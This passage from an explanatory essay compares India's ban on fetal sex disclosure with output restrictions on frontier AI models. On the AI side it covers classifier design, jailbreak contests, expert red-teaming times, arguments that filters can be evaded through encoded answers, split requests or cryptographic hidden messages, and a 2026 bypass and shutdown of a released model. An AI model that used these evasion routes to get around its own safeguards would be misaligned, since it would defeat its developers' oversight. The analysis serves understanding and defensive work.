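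Some young women may have benefited. In the same households, the ban is associated with a 5.3-percentage-point fall in the share of them married at 15 and a 5.6-point rise in the share in work. Rastogi and Sharma suggest that with more women competing for husbands, each took longer to find one. But the number of women rose by less than 1%, which seems too small to explain this change as well.

### Girls' health and survival

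Nandi's study, *The Unintended Effects of a Ban on Sex-Selective Abortion on Infant Mortality*, found little sign that girls who would otherwise have been aborted died of neglect instead. A summary by his institute, One Health Trust (2014), adds that overall infant mortality did not change.

Dasgupta and Sharma (2021), in *Can Legal Bans on Sex Detection Technology Reduce Gender Discrimination?*, found the opposite. (Aparajita Dasgupta is not the Das Gupta who studied China and South Korea.) They pooled four national health surveys and compared girls born between 1985 and 2005 with their own brothers. After the ban, girls' mortality relative to their brothers' rose by 17–18% in the first month of life and by 10–12% before age five. Among second and later children, girls' height and weight for their age also fell relative to their brothers', by about 0.17 and 0.16 standard deviations.

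The studies' results differ partly because they use different surveys. When Dasgupta and Sharma applied a model like Nandi's to their own data, they still found a rise in girls' relative infant mortality, though a weaker one. Comparing siblings also affects the results, since Nandi found a small rise when he did so.

But the result of the sibling comparison may reflect a general improvement in survival rather than neglect. Newborn boys are naturally more fragile than girls. Before the ban, girls in these data were 1.6 percentage points less likely than their brothers to die in the first month, and afterwards this advantage was about half as large. Such a gap tends to shrink as infant deaths become rarer, even if parents treat girls the same as before. Dasgupta and Sharma allow for trends in each state's mortality, but not for a trend in the difference between girls and boys. In their favour,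 they found no significant change in the gap during the ten years before the ban, and a rise in girls' relative newborn mortality immediately after it.

The published version of the study, Dasgupta and Sharma's *How does a ban on sex-selective abortions affect child health?* (2024), has a different main result, which is that mortality rose for both girls and boys in families with a first-born girl. Their summary of the same title puts the rise at about 26% of the average death rate, whereas the 2021 draft put it at 11–15%. Sharma's *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education* (2023) reports no sign that the health gap between sisters and brothers widened within these families. The gap between girls and boys did widen across all families, because girls were more likely to be born into large, poor families.

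On this account, the ban did harm mainly through crowding, as couples kept trying for a son. After the ban, the yearly chance of a birth rose by 0.7 percentage points in families with a first-born girl relative to families with a first-born boy. The sample has about 1.02 million children and 4.56 million years of mothers' lives, or roughly 22 births per 100 mother-years, so the increase in births is about 3%. An increase that small seems unlikely to explain a rise of a quarter in child deaths.

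Rastogi and Sharma found no significant effect on family size. They used a single survey, and for this test they included only the poorer 60% of households and excluded every mother who had children both before and after 1996. The excluded mothers were the best placed to respond to the ban by having another child, so the larger study had a better chance of detecting a small effect.

The spread of ultrasound in India gives a rough idea of how many girls could die because of a ban. *On the Quantity and Quality of Girls* (Anukriti, Bhalotra and Tam, 2021) found that as scanners spread, girls' deaths before age five fell relative to boys', because more of the girls who were born were wanted. For every three girls aborted, one more girl survived to age five. (An earlier Indian study found no such improvement in survival.) If a ban exactly reversed this, one more girl would die before age five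 for every three born because of the ban. Those deaths would be terrible, but the ban would still leave two more girls alive.

### Who could still buy a scan

The rise in girls' births was concentrated among poorer families. In families with a first-born girl, Rastogi and Sharma estimate a rise of 6.7 percentage points in the poorest fifth of households, 2.6 and 2.8 points in the next two fifths, and close to zero in the richest two fifths. Among the poorest 60% of households, the whole rise came from rural areas.

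Their explanation is that richer families could pay for illegal scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Indian radiologists act on sex-selective abortions* (2011) estimates that an illegal scan cost 10 to 20 times as much as an ordinary one. A senior radiologist told the site that well-off couples could go to Dubai or Singapore instead, where the process was legal and sometimes cheaper.

These estimates are too unreliable to show how steep the gradient was. After the correction for having few comparison states, none of the five is statistically significant. The figure for the poorest fifth is also implausibly high for India in the 1990s. If all of it came from families with a first-born girl, their later children would have included at least 138 boys per 100 girls without the ban, which is in the range of second births in China in the 2000s.

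Rastogi and Sharma also tested whether rich couples were escaping the ban by crossing state borders. When they left out the states next to Maharashtra and to Jammu and Kashmir, the estimated rise in girls' births across all households went from 2.5 points to between 9 and 10, though they describe the results as unchanged. The estimate for those neighboring states alone is 2.9 points. No average of 2.9 and 9 can be 2.5, so something else must differ between the models.

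Still, a ban would plausibly affect poor people most. Rich families had used sex selection more, so according to Anukriti and colleagues, the spread of ultrasound had already shifted girls' births towards poorer households. A ban that mainly stops poor couples from using sex selection adds to that shift.

### Rural patients without scanners

A disclosure ban withholds only one fact, but the rules that support it are much broader. *Ultrasound in rural India* (Phutke, Laux and colleagues, 2018) describes their effect from a rural hospital in the state of Chhattisgarh. By law, only radiologists, and obstetricians who have taken a six-month course, may buy ultrasound machines or perform scans. Few rural obstetricians can leave their patients for that long, and government radiologists work in district hospitals or larger ones. As a result, many rural clinics cannot legally keep a scanner.

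An ultrasound machine can also show a blood clot in a leg or guide a needle into a fluid-filled lung. It is cheap and portable, and it can run on a battery when the power fails. A village doctor without one must rely on a physical examination or an X-ray, or send the patient to a distant city. Phutke and colleagues call this almost a "poverty tax". It resembles over-blocking by an AI classifier, except that many of the people who lose out are not pregnant.

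They admit that nobody has studied these side effects extensively. Rural India is also short of doctors, so looser rules would not put a scanner in every clinic. Clinicians now scan 78% of pregnancies, so the loss probably falls mostly on patients who need scans for other reasons. Regulators have already exempted eye doctors, whose probes cannot show a fetus.

Phutke and colleagues want shorter courses and want radiologists to be able to register machines at rural clinics they supervise remotely. In a similar effort, Tamil Nadu has trained over 250 medical officers in basic pregnancy scans at more than 125 health centres, with support from specialists in Chennai.

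To limit misuse, they propose that every machine should store images the operator cannot delete, for officials to check. Kolhapur, a district in Maharashtra, tried an early version in 2010 with external recorders called silent observers. Operators could easily detach them, and the sex ratio at birth did not improve. Even a tamper-proof recorder would show where the operator had pointed the probe but not what he told the parents.

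### Doctors under suspicion

The record-keeping rules also burden doctors who never disclose the sex. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a few missing entries on a form might bring a warning in one place and the seizure of a machine in another. One radiologist described a raid that closed 100 centres for three days, after which newspapers named half of the doctors. A clinic's patients generally live within about two kilometres, so such publicity can ruin it. He thought officials were going after "soft targets" because they could not stop the real offenders.

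Abortion providers also have reason to fear prosecution, because they cannot easily tell why a woman wants to end a pregnancy. Dasgupta and Sharma write that bans on sex selection have reduced access to safe abortion for women with other reasons, but they give no figures. If only about 3% of abortions are sex-selective, most of the women a fearful doctor turns away will have other reasons. Anukriti and colleagues cite an estimate that unsafe abortion causes 9% of maternal deaths in India, so even a small reduction in access could lead to more deaths.

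### The argument over replacing the ban

In 2016 Maneka Gandhi, then India's minister for women and children, raised the idea of making sex determination compulsory so that officials could register and monitor every pregnancy with a girl. Scroll.in reported that the Indian Medical Association, a national body of doctors, supported the idea. Gandhi then said she had only been discussing ways to enforce the existing law.

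The association's president, R.V. Asokan, revived the proposal in 2024. According to Udayavani's *Why not detect sex of foetus, then protect girl child* (2024), he suggested determining the sex before birth and then protecting the girls. He argued that a social evil cannot have a medical solution, and that a ban would merely replace abortion with infanticide. That October he called for legalizing prenatal sex tests, saying that three decades of the ban had not significantly improved the sex ratio (OdishaBytes' *Medical Body Chief Calls For Legalising Prenatal Gender Determination In India* (2024)).

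The evidence for infanticide is weak. Nandi generally found no rise in girls' relative mortality, and the published study by Dasgupta and Sharma found that boys died more often too, which infanticide of girls would not explain. The sex ratio might have been worse without the ban, so a poor ratio does not prove that the ban failed. Ahankari, Myles and colleagues (2016) defended the law in *PCPNDT seems to benefit India’s birth sex ratios*, arguing that it appears to help, though their study of Maharashtra had no comparison group.

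Asokan's alternative of monitoring every girl from the womb onwards also looks impractical. Deccan Herald's *Flawed argument, weak alternative* calls it very unrealistic and considers the present law much easier to implement. China already had family planning workers, but they watched only some pregnancies, and sex selection moved to the others. If doctors could disclose the sex, a couple could also take abortion pills before any official visited. Officials would then have to investigate women who had miscarried, whereas the present law focuses on doctors and presumes that a woman was under pressure.

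Defenders of the ban blame poor enforcement for its results. An article in The Wire Science calls the Act one of India's poorly implemented laws and criticises doctors for trying to weaken it. According to The BMJ, courts convicted only 206 doctors in about a decade, too few to suggest a campaign against the profession. But a doctor can lose a machine or a reputation without being convicted, so enforcement that is too weak to deter offenders can still seriously burden everyone else.

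Changing parents' minds might reduce the harm to girls without lifting the ban. India's national campaign for girls, which began in 2015, combined advertising about the value of daughters with tighter policing of sex selection. Sharma reports that it increased girls' births and narrowed the gap in infant deaths, mainly by improving girls' survival in families with a first-born girl. Dasgupta and Sharma's 2021 draft found no effect on births, but it covered only the first 18 months. Because the advertising and the policing came together, we can't tell from either result how much the advertising achieved alone.

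## How output restrictions on frontier models work and how well they hold in tests

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can check every request and answer that passes through them and block forbidden answers, whereas no inspector can listen to what every doctor tells a patient.

### One request through the layers

Suppose a user asks a model how to purify a restricted chemical. The first safeguard is built into the model through refusal training, in which the developer rewards it for declining such requests. This safeguard can draw on a lot of information, because the model has the whole conversation and must understand a request to answer it. But the developer also trains the model to be helpful, and a jailbreak often presents the forbidden request as something the model ought to help with.

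Refusal training used to be a weak defence on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of jailbreaks about chemical weapons on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which blocked only 14% of them. (Mrinank Sharma is not the Sharma who studied India's ban.) The researchers had discarded any prompt that failed against a model without refusal training, so Claude would probably have refused far more than 14% of plain requests. Newer models do better. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

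Next, a classifier reads the request. Sharma and colleagues describe using a language model trained for that one task. Its training examples come from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers on every topic, and the developer then varies them by having them translated, reworded and disguised. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and retrain the classifier. This layer misses requests that look innocent until the model starts to answer them.

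Another classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In the 2025 design, this classifier didn't have the user's request, so it could miss an answer in an agreed code, like the Indian doctor's blue pen. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

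When a classifier blocks something, the user gets a refusal or, with Claude Fable 5, an answer from a less capable model. This fallback makes mistaken blocks less harmful, because an honest user still gets some help, but it doesn't catch more misuse than a refusal.

The last safeguard covers whole accounts. OpenAI looks for misuse in past activity and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk. People who try to break a filter usually trigger it many times first, so a provider can identify them from their blocked requests even if the successful request looked innocent. But by then they already have the answer, and a banned user may be able to open a new account.

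### How many harmless requests a filter blocks

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The ratio between the two depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are:

Harmless requests blocked per harmful request caught = ((1 − s) × f) ÷ (s × t)

Here s is the share of all requests that are harmful, f is the share of harmless requests the classifier blocks, and t is the share of harmful requests it catches.

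Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, so 10 million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. The table shows one classifier at three thresholds. The middle row uses roughly the rates that Sharma and colleagues measured for an improved version of their system, and the rates in the other two rows are assumed.

| Threshold | Share of harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Blocked per one caught |
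|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 800 | 5,000 | 6 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.38% | 950 | 38,000 | 40 |
| Low | 99% | 2% | 990 | 200,000 | 202 |

The averages in the last column obscure how many harmless requests are blocked to catch the last few harmful ones. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 162,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 4,050 for each extra catch. That might be justified to block help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but hardly to block help with defacing a website.

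The share of requests that are harmful matters just as much. At the middle threshold, the classifier would block about 4 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, and about 400 if 1 in 100,000 were. Developers can't easily measure this share because their counts leave out the harmful requests their classifiers miss.

The 0.38% increase in refusals is also uncertain. It amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, so the filter would wrongly block a chemist much more often than someone asking for recipes.

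OpenAI warned that, at launch, Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol. If both are right, many of these interruptions presumably come from the classifiers and monitors around the model.

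### Paying people to break the filter

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. Its first contest offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None found a method that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

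But the prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built the improved version, which stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical weapons questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own account, reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

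The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas outside the contest it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system, which replaces the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. This classifier reads the answer together with the request, so it has a better chance of recognising a coded answer, but screening takes 50% more compute.

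To reduce computation, they built a cascade in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it only passes cases on and never refuses them.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

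They also ran contests with eight test questions. In the table, a serious break is a single attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
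| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. If the 2025 design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final version would add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain because there were few breaks. At the 2025 design's rate, testers of the final version would have expected 3.7 serious breaks, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an improvement. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, which makes the results harder to compare.

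Over-blocking fell less than the paper's abstract suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of queries. From that rate, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

Nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. This is encouraging, but contests don't always attract the best attackers. Contestants also found no jailbreak that fully broke the plain cascade, but experts outside the contest found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

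### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs experts who try to break the restrictions on AI systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reports that they found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, but that some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Getting the earlier one to answer forbidden biology questions took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The later one took more than 7 hours and required a new method.

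Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and biology is one of the most heavily defended fields. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that month, Davies (2025) gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes these gaps mostly to how much work developers put into their defences. Across the models in a public contest, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so developers can't count on more capable models being harder to jailbreak.

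In spring 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours may be progress for hacking, if hacking was among the fields where a jailbreak used to take 10 minutes, but it is no improvement on the seven hours for biology.

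GPT-5.6 followed in July. Its safety documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, describes more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. According to a summary of that document by the security company Penligent, AISI still found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours.

These times probably understate what an outsider would need. For an earlier round of tests on biology, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and access to its monitoring models' reasoning. It also switched off some protections so testers could attack others separately. But expert hours may soon be the wrong measure of difficulty, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

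Less skilled attackers can look for a jailbreak that already exists. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models against 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques, 1,000 of them random and 500 designed by experts. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field. They found 63 random and 385 expert-designed universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 random and 231 expert-designed ones for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that finding one by random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

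Passing Timm and colleagues' test is much easier than resisting AISI's attacks. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful. GPT-5.5 also came through it without a universal jailbreak, although AISI had jailbroken a version of that model in six hours. The test does distinguish models that resist low-effort attacks from models that don't, and a user whom Claude refuses can try one of the less resistant models.

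### Why no filter can be perfect

Glukhov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably block answers according to their meaning. A capable model can encode its answer when asked, and the user can then decode it. The filter may detect nothing forbidden in the encoded text.

They also show that judging meaning can be undecidable, which means that no procedure gets every case right. For example, mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine what every possible program will do when it runs. A filter therefore can't reliably judge every program a model might write.

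The argument about disguised answers holds only if the model can do the conversion accurately and the filter lets through text it can't interpret. A developer can instead block anything unreadable, as Sharma and colleagues tried to do with coded communication, but this also blocks some people who have honest reasons for using encoded text. Undecidability is a weaker objection in practice, because a filter that fails on some programs can still be right about nearly all the ones people ask for.

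Glukhov and colleagues also argue that, even without disguise, a user may be able to assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones. For example, a filter might protect an employee's salary but allow questions about a department's total pay. A user can then work out the salary by asking for the total before and after that employee joined and subtracting one from the other.

Splitting a request into parts works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them. An expert often will, but Sharma and colleagues are mainly worried about non-experts. A developer can also look for related requests across an account's conversations, but that won't help if the user gets the parts from different companies.

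Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion using cryptography. Developers want filters to use much less computation than the model. But some cryptographic puzzles take a minimum amount of computation to solve, so a request could contain a hidden message that the model can uncover and the filter can't. The filter couldn't distinguish this request from a harmless one, so it would have to allow both or block both. Ball and colleagues find similar barriers to filtering the model's answers.

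Their result assumes that these puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that the filter is weaker than the model, and that the filter can't see the model's internal workings. The last assumption doesn't hold for Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal numbers. A model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, so a probe may detect that meaning, though nobody has shown that it always will. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't separate a model's intelligence from its judgment, which is a reason to keep improving refusal training instead of relying on outside filters.

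### What an imperfect filter can still do

A filter that some experts can break may still stop or delay many other people. Sharma and colleagues argue this for projects with many steps, such as producing a chemical weapon. Their most successful contestant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps and each needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Disclosing fetal sex takes only one step, so a restriction that sometimes fails offers much less protection there.

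This calculation overstates the filter's protection because it treats the steps as independent, whereas a universal jailbreak works on nearly all of them at once. An attacker can also retry a failed question or look up a missing step elsewhere. And the 60% figure comes from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions while applying two attacks that disguise requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. An expert might notice the mistakes, but a novice following instructions for something dangerous probably wouldn't. But the gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

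How much a high cost of attack protects a model also depends on how long each jailbreak keeps working. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and takes seven hours to find a jailbreak, for a total of $1,050. That comes to $210 per use if the developer fixes the gap after five uses, but only about 10 cents if 10,000 people use the jailbreak first. Finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly can therefore matter as much as making them hard to discover. A developer can update its filter for every user at once, and OpenAI plans to have a team respond to new jailbreaks around the clock.

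AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, though it doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse. During this delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", defenders can use the same ability to prepare, for instance by repairing software before attackers learn to exploit it. The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders prepare and how soon someone else releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

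## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model released under two sets of rules

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of companies that defend or supply critical software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The company hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. By 9 June it thought it had them, and that day it released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners.

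Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on.

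Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks of the filters. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for one without success, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on the two models for 30 days, including that of business customers.

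### Complaints about blocked requests

Anthropic reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this average doesn't show which users were blocked. A rate just under 5% could mean that every user triggers the safeguards occasionally, or that one user in 25 triggers them in every session.

The complaints suggest something closer to the second. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026)). *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, from SpeechMap, a project that measures what AI models refuse to discuss, reports that journalists at The Verge and NBC News found that questions such as "what are mitochondria" set off the biology filter.

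Anthropic had expected this. It blocked almost all biology at launch because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That tradeoff was good for programmers and lawyers, but biologists got Opus 4.8, which was already available.

### The safeguard users couldn't see

A fourth safeguard, unlike the others, let Fable 5 answer but made the answer less useful without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing it from the system card, Anthropic's 319-page safety document for the two models. The safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier AI, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, and worked by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1%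 of organisations.

Researchers were furious, and within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms.

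Anderljung and Hazell make a similar case for secrecy, but here it hid the restriction from honest users too. An engineer who sees a refusal can switch to another model in a minute, but one who gets subtly worse advice may spend days acting on it. All other users also have to wonder whether a poor answer is deliberate.

The visible version of the restriction still blocked the same kind of work. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic said it kept the restriction partly for national security, because foreign adversaries could use Claude to get more performance from their own chips.

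### The bypass and the shutdown

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Fortune (2026), but on 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a White House call scheduled to discuss something else. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening and the next morning (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

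Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

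Customers reached Fable 5 through servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners, so one letter was enough to get it removed worldwide in under five hours. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that export controls can only work where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a good objection for software that people can copy, but less so for a model they can only use through a company's servers.

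The legal basis was less secure. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the United States had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. It is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as exporting it, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to such cases. Rozenshtein argues that the government might be able to treat particular dangerous answers as exports, but that a ban on all foreign use would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters did not work.

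### Did the filters fail?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them.

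Officials described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia could deploy the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", but a source close to the company said it had never refused to fix anything (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issued the letter, later told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

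Anthropic's tests measure what this bypass produced, but they can't measure what the next one might produce, and the officials' worry makes more sense if it is about the next one. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people can easily break the safeguards, the public version is dangerous too. An official told Axios that weaker models posed no such threat, which fits this reasoning. On this view it doesn't matter that Haiku could have written the same code, because Haiku has no stronger capabilities for its filter to block.

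But the argument depends on the word "easily", and one narrow gap is poor evidence for it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later examined both the original safeguards and their replacements, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department had shut the model down over filters that its own experts thought were good.

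### Why the government turned to access

Officials say they first asked Anthropic to repair the filter or pause the release, and cut off access only when that failed. Training and testing a better classifier takes longer than turning off a model, which a company can do in an evening. Restricting access was also easier legally. The Commerce Department has long had power over who may receive a technology, but no statute let it set a classifier's threshold. Similarly, Indian lawmakers began to regulate who could own a scanner after finding that they could not police what doctors said.

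The order was a poor match for the problem because it covered Mythos 5, whose users had no cybersecurity filter to get around. Amazon's finding was therefore no reason to think Mythos 5 had become more dangerous. Mythos 5's users also had the most to gain from it. Mozilla had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in one version of Firefox, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told the magazine that the administration's real goal was to block everyone, including Americans.

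Mythos 5 also came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return for a set of American organisations, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. This order makes sense because the filter matters much less when the developer knows and trusts every user.

### The return and the wider safety margin

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only the technique Anthropic trained the classifier to catch, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks,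 work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

After the return Anthropic also published what its cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
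| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The second row covers work that many security professionals do every day. Anthropic blocks this work because it can't tell who is asking, so the output restriction here substitutes for an access restriction that Anthropic hasn't finished building.

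The third row explains much of the dispute. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably fine, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June unlocked only requests within the margin. But a larger margin blocks more ordinary requests, so people can truthfully report more bypasses even when all they got was an ordinary answer.

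### A scale for jailbreaks

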